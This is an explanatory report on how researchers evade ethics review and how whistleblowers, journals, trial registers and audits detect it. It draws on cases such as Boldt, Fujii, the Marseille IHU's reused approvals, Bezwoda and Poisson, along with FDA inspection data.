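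On 29 June 2000 federal officials told the university that they had suspended government-funded research there. This was almost a year after Mathias first became concerned and three months after the trial stopped. The university then told patients the real reason the trial had stopped, disbanded the Tulsa ethics committee and began investigating all 75 clinical trials on the campus. News On 6 (2000) reported that an FDA audit listed 57 deficiencies in how the team made and dispensed the vaccine. These deficiencies are strong evidence that the trial was badly run, but they don't establish that McGee knowingly evaded review.

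Of the 96 patients in the trial, 26 died. News On 6's *University research suspended after government raises patient concerns* reported that a university official said nothing indicated the vaccine was the cause. The patients had been seriously ill to begin with, and at least one, Rosemarie Whisman, wanted the trial to continue because she saw it as her last hope. Like many of Halford's volunteers, she had little reason to complain, so the warning had to come from the staff.

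Mathias was on medical leave when she spoke to News On 6. Federal officials had acted on her evidence far more decisively than Karolinska's leaders later acted on Grinnemo's. The federal officials had no stake in McGee's success, and they could stop the university's research.

### The people He Jiankui told

He Jiankui's confidants had much less to lose than Mathias or the Stockholm doctors. Many were eminent scientists in another country, and he had no power over their careers. According to Science's *The untold story of the circle of trust* (2019), Ryan Ferrell, the public-relations specialist He hired, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing before the news broke. They included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives, and people who had written an American national academies report on gene editing.

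Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, had the clearest knowledge. In April 2018 He Jiankui emailed him under the subject line "Success!" to say that a woman was pregnant with an edited embryo. Associated Press' *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (2019) quotes Mello's reply, obtained through a public records request. Mello objected that "you are risking the health of the child you are editing" and saw no medical need for the editing. He wrote, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Mello remained an adviser to He Jiankui's biotechnology company.

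Three Stanford academics, William Hurlbut, Matthew Porteus and Stephen Quake, had extensive contact with He Jiankui over several years. They knew or strongly suspected that he intended to make gene-edited babies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018). Quake, He Jiankui's former fellowship adviser, later gave The New York Times several years of their emails. Hurlbut said publicly that He Jiankui "did not do this in a corner" and that many people had known and encouraged him. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Recent Human Germline Editing News* noted that Stanford investigated the three. In April 2019, the university cleared them of taking part in the research.

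Some confidants had not believed that He Jiankui would go through with creating gene-edited babies, and others had raised concerns with him that he ignored, according to Sentinel Colorado. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that those who spoke about it afterwards said they had felt uneasy and defended their silence by saying they had been unsure of his intentions. That is a reasonable explanation for someone who heard only about plans in 2017, but not for Mello, who learned that the pregnancy had begun.

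Another likely reason is that a private objection feels like doing one's part. When dozens of people know, each can also suppose that someone closer to the work will report it. De Peuter and Storms say that common reasons for silence include believing that one is too distant to get involved and believing that somebody else will act.

The confidants also had no obvious place to report. An American scientist would have had to work out which Chinese university, hospital or ministry was responsible, and might have reached someone who already approved. Still, both the national health commission and He Jiankui's university said they had known nothing, so a letter to either would have given them a reason to ask to see the project's approval. A letter in April 2018 would have come too late to prevent the twins' conception, but probably in time to prevent the second pregnancy.

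### How often witnesses report, and what happens to them

Horbach and colleagues surveyed academic staff at eight European universities between March and August 2017. Of 20,815 people, 1,126 took part, and 194 answered open questions about a case of misconduct they had witnessed or heard about. Professors said the case had been reported 67% of the time, compared with 37% for associate professors, 35% for postdoctoral researchers and 39% for doctoral students and teaching assistants. Staff with permanent contracts reported 59% of cases and those on temporary contracts 31%. Reporting rates differed little between men and women.

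These figures come from fewer than 1% of the staff, and senior people were over-represented, so they are only a rough guide. But they fit the Hwang case, in which a student retracted her account while she worked for him and Ryu came forward after he had left.

Reporting also depended on the kind of misconduct. Witnesses said that 11 of 13 cases of fabrication were reported, but only 16 of 49 authorship disputes. Evasion of review probably resembles an authorship dispute while the witness has only a doubt about paperwork, and resembles fabrication once someone has checked and found that the experiment had no approval, which is a clear violation.

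Reporting often achieved little. Of the professors, 34% saw some constructive change, compared with 17% of the doctoral students and teaching assistants. Only 7% of permanent staff and no temporary staff mentioned negative consequences. Horbach and colleagues infer that people fear reprisals more than they experience them. But the people with most to fear often stayed silent, and the survey doesn't show what would have happened if they had spoken.

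Studies of known whistleblowers have found worse outcomes. In De Peuter and Storms's review of these studies, only between a third and 40% of whistleblowers in science reported no negative effects, and between 15% and 43% were pressured to drop their allegations. The most serious reprisals were the least common, and most whistleblowers said they would do the same again. The difference from the European survey may come partly from the questions, since Horbach and colleagues asked what the outcome was and whether anything had changed, but did not ask directly about reprisals.

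The delay at Karolinska was not unusual either. De Peuter and Storms cite an analysis of 120 misconduct cases from the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research. In 28% of them, someone had already reported the misconduct without success, and the misconduct typically lasted about four years.

### Should reporting be a duty?

In 2009 a committee of the American national academies wrote that "someone who has witnessed misconduct has an unmistakable obligation to act". Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, took a similar view of He Jiankui's confidants, though he called their responsibility ethical rather than legal. A formal duty would make it harder for each of 60 people to leave the matter to the others. It might also protect a junior witness from accusations of disloyalty, since she could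 say she had no choice. Yet in 2000, the latest year for which De Peuter and Storms found figures, only 29% of American research institutions explicitly required staff to report fraud.

De Peuter and Storms argue that a duty to report misconduct would currently do more harm than good. Whistleblowers often suffer, and institutions often fail to protect them. If silence also became an offence, a doctoral student who discovered her supervisor's fraud would risk her career whether she spoke up or not. She might not even know whether the duty applied, because institutions define misconduct differently. De Peuter and Storms consider it immoral to condemn someone for refusing to sacrifice a career, and would reconsider a duty only if the protection of whistleblowers and attitudes toward them greatly improved.

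Their case is persuasive for junior staff and for offences such as plagiarism. It is weaker when an experiment puts people in danger, because a colleague's silence then leaves the participants at risk. It is also weaker for senior people who do not depend on the suspect. A duty to speak up that applied only to these senior people would have covered Mello and the Stanford academics, but not the student in Hwang's laboratory.

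In Stockholm, however, a duty to report would have made no difference, because the doctors reported without one. Swedish law already required the university to investigate suspected misconduct, but the vice-chancellor still took nine months to appoint a reviewer. An enforceable deadline for responding to reports would have helped the patient in Krasnodar more.

De Peuter and Storms would rather make reporting safer. They recommend an experienced adviser whom a witness can consult in confidence before making a formal complaint, and joint complaints, which are harder to dismiss as one person's grudge. Anonymity helps too, but investigators cannot ask an anonymous witness follow-up questions.

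The US False Claims Act also rewards whistleblowers, who can sue on the government's behalf to recover misspent federal money and keep up to 30% of it. A whistleblower who exposed scientific fraud at Duke University received $33.8 million in 2019. The Act would not have helped against He Jiankui, because he paid for his experiment himself.

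## What do journals, readers and public registers catch?

A witness who works for the suspect may risk their career by speaking up, but a reader in another country usually doesn't, and can compare the finished paper with everything else the researcher has published. However, that reader sees only what the researcher chose to write, and papers typically cover ethics review in one sentence.

### A sentence and an approval number

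Medical journals require a statement on ethics review, which often includes the committee's approval number, but few journals ask to see the approval letter. Peer reviewers, the outside experts who judge whether the science is sound, have no list of the world's ethics committees and can't tell from the wording whether the statement is true. Tramèr (2011), in *The Boldt debacle*, suspected that such declarations "are often empty phrases".

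Martin Tramèr was then editor-in-chief of the European Journal of Anaesthesiology, which had tightened its rule in July 2010. Authors now had to give the names of the committee and its chair, the committee's address, the protocol number and the date of approval. The editors sent back manuscripts that lacked these details. Most authors supplied them within days, but a dozen manuscripts never came back. Some of their authors may have had no approval, though others may have found a less demanding journal.

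In *Identification of ethics committees based on authors’ disclosures*, Zoccatelli, Tramèr and Elia (2018) tested whether these details let anyone check an approval. They took 74 articles from the journal's 2011 issues that declared approval for research on people, and tried to find and write to each committee. Fewer than half of the articles gave all five details, despite the rule. They identified the committee for 44 articles, received answers about 36 and confirmed approval for only 24, about a third of the total.

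No committee said outright that an approval was false. Four had trouble consulting their archives, and two in Austria cited data protection. When the team wrote to one Polish committee, the article's own author replied, enclosing what appeared to be an approval for a different, larger study. Committees confirmed approval for 44% of the articles that gave all five details and 23% of the rest. The team contacted committees about four years after publication, so an editor who asked at submission would probably get more answers. Still, a reader who gets no reply cannot tell whether the approval was invented or the committee's office is badly run.

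### What a register's dates reveal

Readers can check for themselves whether a trial was registered. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members edit leading medical journals, announced that its member journals would publish a trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had entered it in a public register by the day the first participant joined. The Declaration of Helsinki added a registration requirement in 2008, according to *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* (Pscheidl, Weber and colleagues, 2025). The ICMJE rule was mainly meant to stop researchers from hiding unwelcome results or reporting only the favourable ones, but it can also help to expose unreviewed work.

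If a paper says its first patient joined in March but the register shows that the trial was registered in September, outsiders had no public record of the trial for six months. A reader then has good reason to ask whether an ethics committee knew of it. He Jiankui registered his trial some 20 months late, which is an extreme example. Late registration alone proves little, because a committee may have approved the trial long before it was registered. *When are clinical trials registered?* lists innocent explanations, such as researchers not knowing the rule or not realising that their study counts as a trial, and deliberate ones, such as wanting to hide negative results.

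Many journals enforce the rule poorly. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 improperly registered trials submitted to The BMJ, a British medical journal, between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 146 were registered late, by a median of 193 days, 23 were not registered at all, and seven were in registers that the ICMJE does not accept. Journals later published 155 of the 176, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's rule. Only about one in six of the published papers openly mentioned the problem.

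The BMJ asked authors on its submission form whether they had registered their trial prospectively. Of the 72 who had registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question, but an editor can disprove a false answer in minutes by comparing the trial's registration date with its start date. Some researchers later change the start date in the register to make a late registration look prospective, so Blanco and colleagues took the start dates from the manuscripts.

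Compliance has improved from a very low level. A systematic review cited by Blanco and colleagues found that researchers registered 3% of trials on time in 2009 and 21% in 2013. Pscheidl and colleagues examined 188 randomised trials of treatments and preventive drugs for COVID-19 and found that 58% were registered on time. Another 27% were registered late or not at all, and the rest had missing or contradictory dates. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* suggests that some editors overlook late registration while others knowingly accept it, since the ICMJE allows them to judge the circumstances. Many honest researchers register late, so a late entry is a weak sign of evasion.

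### Joachim Boldt's missing approvals

In December 2009 the journal Anesthesia & Analgesia published a study by Joachim Boldt, head of anaesthesia at the Klinikum Ludwigshafen, a hospital in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate. It compared albumin, a blood protein, with hydroxyethyl starch as the fluid for filling the heart-lung machine in 50 patients having heart surgery. The results favoured the starch. Doctors disagreed about how best to replace fluid during surgery. Boldt had published more than 200 papers and had spent much of his career studying such solutions.

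Soon after publication, several readers wrote to the journal that Boldt's measurements of cytokines, proteins involved in inflammation, varied too little from patient to patient to be believable. Steven Shafer, the editor-in-chief, agreed and saw the same problem in the blood-gas results. He said in Retraction Watch's *Top German anesthesiologist’s cardiac surgery paper retracted over “very serious misrepresentations”* (2010) that such things are obvious only once someone has noticed them. Several specialists had reviewed the paper without noticing the problem, and Shafer had missed it too, although he had particular expertise in blood gases.

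The first signal concerned the numbers, and Shafer discovered the missing approval only when he investigated. Boldt cooperated at first but then stopped, and Shafer turned to the state medical association, whose ethics committee had been solely responsible for research in the state since 2001. On 25 October 2010, nine months after Shafer first raised questions, the association told him that the study had no ethics approval, informed consent, randomisation or follow-up questionnaire, all of which the paper had described. The journal retracted the paper three days later, and the hospital later found that Boldt had fabricated the study, according to Anesthesia & Analgesia's *Eleven Editors-in-Chief Issue Joint Statement on Ethical Conduct of Research*.

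The association then checked Boldt's other research back to 1999. On 25 February 2011 it told 18 journals that 88 of his articles lacked ethics approval, and the editors jointly agreed to retract them. The check took only four months because the association could look for each approval in a committee's files. A separate inquiry at the hospital, which had to compare the published results with patients' records, took about 18 months.

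Tramèr went through the articles in his own journal to see how the false statements had worked. In the eight that lacked approval, Boldt's team credited either an "Institutional Review Board" or an "Ethics Committee", although the hospital had neither. Many German hospitals have no committee of their own, but a foreign editor would not necessarily know that. Boldt's team credited the non-existent hospital committee even for a study that the state association had approved. The article on another approved study gave the association's name and a full case number, which any reader could have checked.

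The hospital's inquiry covered 91 articles. Ludwigshafen Hospital's *Hospital Presents Results of Final Report* (2012) says that study files were missing or incomplete for the large majority and that at least 10 articles contained false data. The investigators identified 455 patients whose data Boldt had used. They linked the study drug to one adverse event and could not rule it out as the cause of another, but neither patient suffered lasting harm. The hospital concluded that Boldt's research had harmed nobody. With so many files missing, this conclusion can apply only to the patients the investigators traced.

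Retraction is supposed to warn later readers. Elia, Wager and Tramèr (2014), in *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns*, checked all 88 articles in January 2013, almost two years after the editors' announcement. They wanted each journal to publish a free notice saying who had retracted the article and why, and to keep the article itself free and readable but marked "retracted". Journals had published a notice for 79 of the 88 articles, but only five articles, all in one journal, met every condition.

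Journals had not retracted the remaining nine articles. Two publishers said legal threats from Boldt's co-authors had stopped them from retracting six articles. Elia and colleagues suspected that some editors and publishers saw a missing approval as a minor matter because it does not fit the usual definitions of misconduct, though none of those they contacted gave that reason. One journal went too far and deleted the entire contents of 11 articles, which prevents anyone from studying what Boldt had claimed.

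Retraction Watch's *Now, 240* puts Boldt's total at 240 retractions, the most of any author on its list. In February 2026 the European Journal of Anaesthesiology retracted eight more of his articles, which Tramèr and his colleagues had chosen not to retract in 2011. One dated from 1987, when Boldt worked at the University of Giessen. In 2018 that university had recommended that journals retract every article for which he was the responsible author. Researchers had cited another of the eight, a 2009 article, 62 times since 2011.

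### Yoshitaka Fujii's improbable results

Readers noticed the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii much earlier than they noticed Boldt, but the journals did not follow up their warning. Fujii published many trials of granisetron, a drug against nausea after surgery. In April 2000 three German doctors published a letter whose title called the data from these trials "incredibly nice" (Kranke, Apfel and colleagues, 2000).

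The letter's argument was based on the rates of headache, a common side effect of the drug, in 21 of Fujii's trials. In 13 trials, every treatment group had the same headache rate, and in the other eight the groups differed by no more than one patient. Chance alone should produce larger differences. For example, if one patient in ten gets a headache and each trial compares two groups of 30 people, the groups would have exactly the same number of headaches in about 17% of trials, so 21 trials should yield three or four matches.

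Peter Kranke and colleagues wrote only that there must be "an underlying influence" behind Fujii's data. According to *The Fujii story* (Tramèr, 2013), editors and reviewers at leading anaesthesia journals did not want them to say openly that something was wrong. The journal printed a reply from Fujii "that satisfied nobody" and closed the matter. A year later, Kranke's group showed that Fujii's trials, which made up about two-thirds of all granisetron trials, found a larger benefit than other researchers' trials did. An editorial in the same issue offered an innocent explanation.

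Specialists then quietly avoided Fujii. One anaesthesia journal after another stopped publishing him, apparently by mutual understanding. Tramèr sat on an international panel that met in 2002 to write guidelines on nausea after surgery. By then Fujii had published almost 70 randomised trials on the subject as first author. The panel cited none of them and did not explain why. When it met again in 2005, it left out the drug ramosetron because only Fujii had tested it.

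None of this protected people who were unaware of the doubts about Fujii's work. He moved to journals of surgery, gynaecology and other fields, whose editors probably had not heard of them. Between the two panel meetings he published another 20 trials on nausea, reporting on 1,895 more patients. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist who later did the most to expose Fujii, co-wrote a major review of anti-nausea drugs in 2006 that cited 69 of his papers. Editors might have stopped Fujii by writing to his employer, but rejecting his papers protected only their own journals.

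Donald Miller, editor of the Canadian Journal of Anesthesia, finally wrote that letter in 2011, after Fujii submitted an article about an experiment on dogs. Miller knew of the old doubts, found parts of the new data implausible and alerted a professor at Toho University in Tokyo, where Fujii worked. Miller (2012) recounts in *Retraction of articles written by Dr. Yoshitaka Fujii* that the university found no ethically approved protocol for the study and no way to prove that the data were genuine.

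Toho University then examined Fujii's other work. It removed him from his post on 29 February 2012 for carrying out the research behind eight papers without an ethics committee's approval, according to the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists (2012). The statistical warning had gone unheeded for 11 years, but his removal came about seven months after the university received the journal's request. An employer can check whether its own committee approved a study much faster than it can settle whether data look natural.

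Carlisle's analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials appeared in March 2012, just after the dismissal. When researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups' average age, weight or blood pressure will differ slightly, and statistical theory predicts how widely those averages should scatter over many trials. Carlisle found that the scatter in Fujii's reported data did not match the prediction for 28 of 33 variables. The probability of such results arising by chance ranged from one in 25, which is weak evidence by itself, to less than one in 10<sup>33</sup>. Carlisle (2012) concluded that researchers should exclude Fujii's data from analyses that pool trials.

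This method detects invented or altered numbers, not evasion of review itself. William Halford did inject people with his herpes vaccine, and honest measurements from those experiments would have passed Carlisle's test. The test could expose Boldt and Fujii because they had reported false data as well as evading review.

In April 2012, 23 journal editors asked the institutions where Fujii had worked to vouch for his papers. Of 192 papers, the institutions confirmed nine as authentic. For the other 183, they could not find the original data or found no evidence of ethics approval. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists ran its own inquiry and found that Fujii had been able to continue for so long because his papers rarely specified the hospital or the study period. If anyone asked, he could say the data came from a previous employer or a part-time job. Many of the papers also did not name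 the ethics committee's institution. Requiring Tramèr's five details would have forced Fujii to leave visible gaps or give false information that an editor could check.

### The Marseille institute's reused approvals

The IHU Méditerranée Infection in Marseille became famous in 2020 for promoting the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment, and readers examined its papers unusually closely. In August 2021 Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who scrutinises published research, pointed out problems with the ethics approvals for some of its studies, including research on homeless people. Frank, Florens and colleagues (2023), in *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals*, then noticed the same approval numbers in papers on unrelated subjects.

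They typed the numbers into Google Scholar. One number, 09-022, which belonged to the approval for growing bacteria from stored stool samples, appeared in 248 papers over 12 years. The studies involved children, healthy volunteers and obese patients, in countries including France, Niger and Saudi Arabia. One approved study can properly lead to several papers, but hardly to a set this varied. The team listed 456 papers with possible ethical or legal problems. It could obtain only an outline of the document behind 09-022, and 19 of the 85 journals it contacted replied. One journal, New Microbes and New Infections, had published 135 of the papers, and many members of the institute sat on its editorial board.

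For their 2026 follow-up, Frank and colleagues tried to get the approval documents under a French law that gives the public access to administrative records. They asked the institute for the documents and, after a month without an answer, appealed to the national commission that oversees such requests. The commission said the documents should be public, but the institute still withheld several. Others came from the French medicines regulator, the institute's new leadership and the affiliated hospital. The team obtained 23 of the 68 approvals it wanted.

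The institute had reused its approvals so often that those 23 documents were enough to check 374 papers. At least 304 of the papers did not match the approval they cited, though another passage in the study gives 283, which is still about three-quarters. A paper on a trial of hydroxychloroquine in 80 people with COVID-19 cited a January 2020 approval for a study of why patients medicate themselves. Eighteen unrelated studies, including one on tuberculosis screening published in 2021, cited an approval for a 2011 trial of insecticide-treated underwear against body lice.

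In a much wider search than before, Frank and colleagues screened 2,674 of the institute's publications, of which 1,807 reported research on people, and ended with concerns about 853. Of these, 343 mentioned no ethics approval, 194 described research abroad without mentioning local approval, and at least 75 appeared to have obtained approval only after the research began. Some papers fall into more than one group. Many describe their methods too vaguely for anyone to establish a violation, so the 853 are papers that need an explanation. The strongest evidence concerns 85 papers that explicitly described collecting new data from people. French law generally requires approval from an independent regional committee for such studies, but only eight of the 85 papers reported it.

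Government inspectors found that some of the papers' authors sat on the institute's own committee, which issued most of the approvals. An editor who called the committee to check an approval would therefore probably have been told it was valid. The university was not a reliable check either. Two of the institute's authors cited a review by one of the university's ethics committees that found possible problems in only 2 of 269 papers, although journals have retracted 11. A separate report that the university commissioned on eight papers found that seven broke French law and that the eighth cited the wrong approval. Journals have retracted all eight.

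Some of the suspicions were wrong. Editors cleared 18 of the 871 papers that Frank and colleagues had reported to journals, or about 2%. Many inquiries are unfinished, so the share cleared may rise.

By April 2026 journals had retracted 64 of the institute's papers and attached an expression of concern, a public notice that an article is in doubt, to another 270. The publisher Elsevier issued 170 of those notices. It had appointed an independent ethics adviser by November 2023, but its investigation was still open more than two years later. After the French press had reported the problem, the institute's researchers submitted two more papers that cited 09-022, and journals accepted them.

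### Why this route acts late

Readers can question a study only once it is published, and by then the researchers have usually finished with the participants. Boldt's unapproved articles went back to 1999, more than ten years before anyone wrote to Shafer. Halford was injecting people in hotel rooms by 2013 but did not try to publish results until after the St Kitts trial of 2016. If a company experiments on its users and never publishes the results, readers have nothing to examine.

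A trial register could help catch evasion sooner, but someone avoiding an ethics committee usually won't register the trial. Nobody notices the missing entry until a paper appears.

Late detection can still protect the people in a researcher's next study if someone acts on it. Fujii published for more than a decade after the first warning. Rejecting a manuscript is not enough because the author can send it elsewhere, as the trials submitted to The BMJ show. An editor who suspects a study lacked approval has to tell the author's institution or, if the institution may be compromised, a regulator.

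Frank, Florens and colleagues propose that journals require authors to upload the approval document and enter its number in a searchable form, with a short description of the study. Software could then flag a number that appears in unrelated papers. Editors would also need to read the document, because software wouldn't flag a genuine number issued by a friendly committee. The check would come too late for participants in the first study conducted under a misused number, but the Marseille researchers cited approval number 09-022 for more than a decade. A warning after the second or third unrelated paper could have protected many later participants.

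## What do audits and inspections catch?

Unlike journal readers, auditors can open a study's files while the study is still running. What they catch depends mainly on which records they compare.

### What each check compares

Routine audits take place on a schedule or at random, without suspicion of anyone. Some compare an ethics committee's files with the rules on how committees should work. The FDA closed 86 inspections of ethics committees in fiscal year 2024. Its *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists thin minutes, skipped reviews and votes without enough members present among the faults inspectors noted most often. These inspections can identify a careless committee. Other routine audits look for studies that never reached the committee. They start with a list of research from another source, such as conference abstracts, and check whether each item was approved.

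When someone complains, inspectors compare the allegation with the evidence at the research site. FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) distinguishes these visits from inspections that support a company's application to sell a product, and from periodic visits to permanent bodies such as ethics committees. The type of inspection affects what a researcher can hide. As McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025) explain in *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, the agency normally announces an application inspection in advance and looks at particular trials, while inspectors following up a complaint normally arrive unannounced and may examine several of a researcher's trials.

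In a check of source documents, an auditor compares what the researcher reported with the original records, such as hospital charts, laboratory results and signed consent forms. Seife (2015) writes in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* that an FDA inspector might compare a doctor's progress notes with the data the doctor sent to the trial's sponsor, usually a drug company.

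A test submission checks the reviewers instead of the researchers. The tester sends the reviewers an invented application with serious flaws and compares their decision with the one they should have reached.

### Scott Reuben's two abstracts

In 2008 Hal Jenson, the chief academic officer of Baystate Medical Center in Springfield, Massachusetts, was checking summaries of the studies that staff would present at the hospital's annual spring research week. He noticed that two of them, both by the anaesthetist Scott Reuben, seemed to have no approval from the hospital's ethics committee (Anesthesiology News, *Routine Audit Uncovered Reuben Fraud*, 2009).

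The missing approval could have been innocent, because when several hospitals share a trial, sometimes only those that enrol patients need to approve it. Jenson asked a colleague to speak to Reuben, and the hospital began an investigation. The studies had no approval because Reuben had invented some or all of the data, and in many cases the patients too. By early 2009 the scandal had led to the withdrawal of as many as 21 articles, according to Anesthesiology News. Reuben later pleaded guilty to healthcare fraud over a study of the painkiller Celebrex, for which he had received a $73,000 grant. A federal court sentenced him to six months in jail (*Massachusetts Anesthesiologist and Pain Management Specialist Sentenced for Healthcare Fraud*, Becker's ASC Review).

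Reuben's colleagues could not easily have caught him. Steven Dunn, a doctor in the same practice, often argued with Reuben about pain treatment and began to doubt his own view after Reuben showed him a study that later proved fraudulent. Dunn told Anesthesiology News that if a colleague presents data on seven patients, you can hardly reply that you never saw him treat them. Jenson only had to look for an approval, which he could do without knowing whether the patients existed.

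The check still came late, after Reuben, who had worked at Baystate since 1991, had been falsifying data for years. The check also relied on a list that Reuben had contributed to. If he had not submitted those two abstracts for research week, Jenson would have had nothing to look up.

### Werner Bezwoda's breast cancer trials

Werner Bezwoda, a cancer specialist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, reported two trials in which very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of blood-forming cells, seemed to help women with breast cancer live longer. Several other randomised trials had not confirmed the benefit. Before starting a large international trial to settle the matter, an American team went to Johannesburg to check the records of Bezwoda's more recent trial, presented in 1999.

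The team could see records for only 58 of about 154 patients, and all 58 seemed to have had the high-dose treatment (Weiss, Hudis and Beveridge, 2001, *On-site audits of the two clinical trials reported from South Africa*). The auditors therefore had nobody to compare them with. They saw no signed consent forms, and the university's ethics committee had no record of approving the treatment (Weiss, 2000, *High-dose chemotherapy for high-risk primary breast cancer*). After the visit Bezwoda admitted giving the comparison group a different treatment from the one he had described, and the university dismissed him. He wrote to the head of the medical school that he had acted "in a foolish desire to make the presentation more acceptable", according to the Mail & Guardian.

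The American Society of Clinical Oncology then commissioned an audit of Bezwoda's older trial, published in 1995. Oncology NEWS International's *Bezwoda 1985 Breast Cancer Transplant Study Fraudulent*, whose headline misdates the trial, reports that the auditors searched more than 15,000 patient files at two hospitals for the trial's 90 patients and found files for 61. Only 27 of the files held enough detail to show whether the patient had been eligible, and 18 of those 27 patients had not been. Bezwoda had reported no deaths from the treatment, but the auditors found at least three possible ones. They concluded that nobody had written the trial's protocol until the audit of the later study.

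For *An On-Site Audit of the South African Trial of High-Dose Chemotherapy*, Weiss, Gill and Hudis (2001) also compared Bezwoda's other published trials with 15 years of the ethics committee's minutes. They found that nine more trials had never gone through review, although the papers said they had.

Anyone at the university could have made that last comparison years earlier, because it needed only a list of papers and the committee's minutes. The committee's chair, Peter Cleaton-Jones, said the university had a strict policy before a study began but that "we have not checked backwards", and he called the logistics overwhelming. That may be true of checking every paper, but a sample would have been manageable, and Bezwoda, who had 188 papers, would have been fairly likely to appear in it. The ethics committee in San Diego had already run a search of this kind in the 1990s.

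The foreign audit team caught Bezwoda because his results were important and disputed, and because other doctors wanted to build on them. Few researchers attract such an audit. An unapproved study of modest interest would probably have stayed in the literature with its false statement uncorrected.

### One patient, two dates

Roger Poisson, a surgeon at St Luc Hospital in Montreal, supplied about 16% of the patients in a landmark trial that made doctors more willing to remove a breast tumour instead of the whole breast. An American research group, the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project, ran the trial from Pittsburgh. In the summer of 1990, a staff member there noticed two copies of the same document about one of Poisson's patients, each with a different date typed on it. The patient was eligible for the study on only one of those dates, according to The Cancer Letter. The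 group's deputy director, Walter Cronin, wasn't alarmed at first and wondered whether a French-speaking hospital kept its records differently.

Poisson had been falsifying records since 1977 to enrol patients the protocol excluded. Time's *Breast Cancer* reports that he kept two sets of medical files, labelled "true" and "false". The federal Office of Research Integrity later documented 115 instances of fraud. His office had sent in progress reports on one woman for two years after her death, though Poisson said a staff member had done this without his knowledge.

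Comparing documents worked here because Poisson's office mistakenly sent both versions. For 13 years, the Pittsburgh group had received paperwork consistent enough to pass. The group then took eight months to suspend him, and the editor of the New England Journal of Medicine said that nobody had told him about the fraud, according to the Roanoke Times. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Proposes Stricter Rules For Grantee Fraud Reporting* (1994) reports that in February 1993 the federal office found his falsified data in the lumpectomy trial and 13 others.

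In 1996, the group's routine quality audits exposed a much smaller case, that of Thomas Philpot, a nurse and data manager who had falsified or fabricated seven follow-up reports on three patients, according to CancerNetwork. So these audits can catch even minor falsification, at least when the person responsible has left a conflicting record.

### Atsunori Kamiya's missing mice

Suppliers' invoices can help expose faked research because researchers usually cannot alter them, whereas they can alter patients' files. In 2019 Atsunori Kamiya of Okayama University in Japan and his colleagues reported in Nature Neuroscience that certain nerves help breast tumours grow. Investigators later calculated that the experiments would have required more animals than the researchers had bought, according to The Transmitter's *Faked results lead to retraction of high-profile cancer neuroscience study*.

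An anonymous reader first exposed the problem in March 2021, pointing out repeated statistical errors in a comment on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers. The count of animal purchases later confirmed the problem, and the investigators found 113 instances of fabrication. The retraction notice also stated that the researchers lacked appropriate ethics approval for using human specimens, which the animal count could not have revealed.

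Kamiya told the investigators that an earthquake in 2018 had destroyed the hard drive with the underlying data. That could explain missing measurements but not missing mice. Purchasing records are independent, meaning that the person under review does not write or control them. Pharmacy and billing records can serve the same purpose.

A university could also make Kamiya's comparison in reverse. If a laboratory buys more animals than its approved studies need, or buys a drug that none of them uses, it may be running an experiment that no committee has reviewed. An auditor could notice these purchases before the experiment produces any results.

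### What inspectors find, and what they miss

Robert Fiddes, a family doctor in southern California, gave up his practice to test drugs because pharmaceutical companies paid him more. *F.D.A. Lags in Banning Researchers After Fraud* (Harris, 2009) reports that his institute in Whittier helped conduct more than 170 drug studies. He put people without high blood pressure into a study of high blood pressure, and falsified data so that people without arthritis could join an arthritis study. California Healthline's *'60 Minutes' Reports on Research Fraud* recounts that he also let a man take an experimental prostate drug despite a heart condition that put him at great risk.

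Fiddes passed audits until a former employee who knew how the institute had produced its patient charts came forward, and federal agents raided the institute in 1997. If someone falsifies both a patient's chart and the report based on it, an auditor who compares the two will find that they agree.

Figures from the FDA show a similar pattern. The agency gives its most serious rating, "official action indicated", when violations are bad enough to call for regulatory action. McGuire and her colleagues, all FDA staff, examined 2,836 routine inspections of drug trials conducted from 2017 to 2023. Only nine inspections, or 0.3%, ended with that rating. Another 18.5% found lesser violations. Inspectors had recommended the most serious rating in 26 cases, but the head office downgraded 18 of them and upgraded one other case to that rating.

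Inspections that follow a complaint find serious violations much more often. In *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters*, Jung, Swann and colleagues (2021) counted 104 serious ratings among 2,248 inspections whose results the FDA sent out between October 2010 and September 2015. Complaints or similar concerns had prompted 80 of those 104 inspections. The other 24 serious ratings came from about 1,800 inspections that supported applications to sell a drug, a rate of just over 1%. If the remaining 445 or so inspections all followed a complaint or report, about 18% of them uncovered serious violations.

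Complaint inspections find violations more often mainly because somebody has already noticed a possible problem for the inspectors to confirm. The low rate in routine inspections is harder to interpret, because it doesn't distinguish honest researchers from those who hide violations well. Most trials behind drug applications may be well run, since companies have a strong financial reason to watch them. But inspectors normally give notice before a routine visit, and some researchers, like Fiddes, may have prepared records that look right.

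These inspections also provide little information about people who never apply for review. Of the 224 violations that Jung and colleagues counted in the 104 serious cases, 16 involved a failure to obtain committee review or to tell the committee about changes and problems, compared with 74 departures from the research plan. Routine inspectors start with the trials listed in a company's application, and a company has little reason to include a trial if it cannot show that a committee approved it. William Halford's herpes vaccine injections in hotel rooms, for example, were not listed in any such application.

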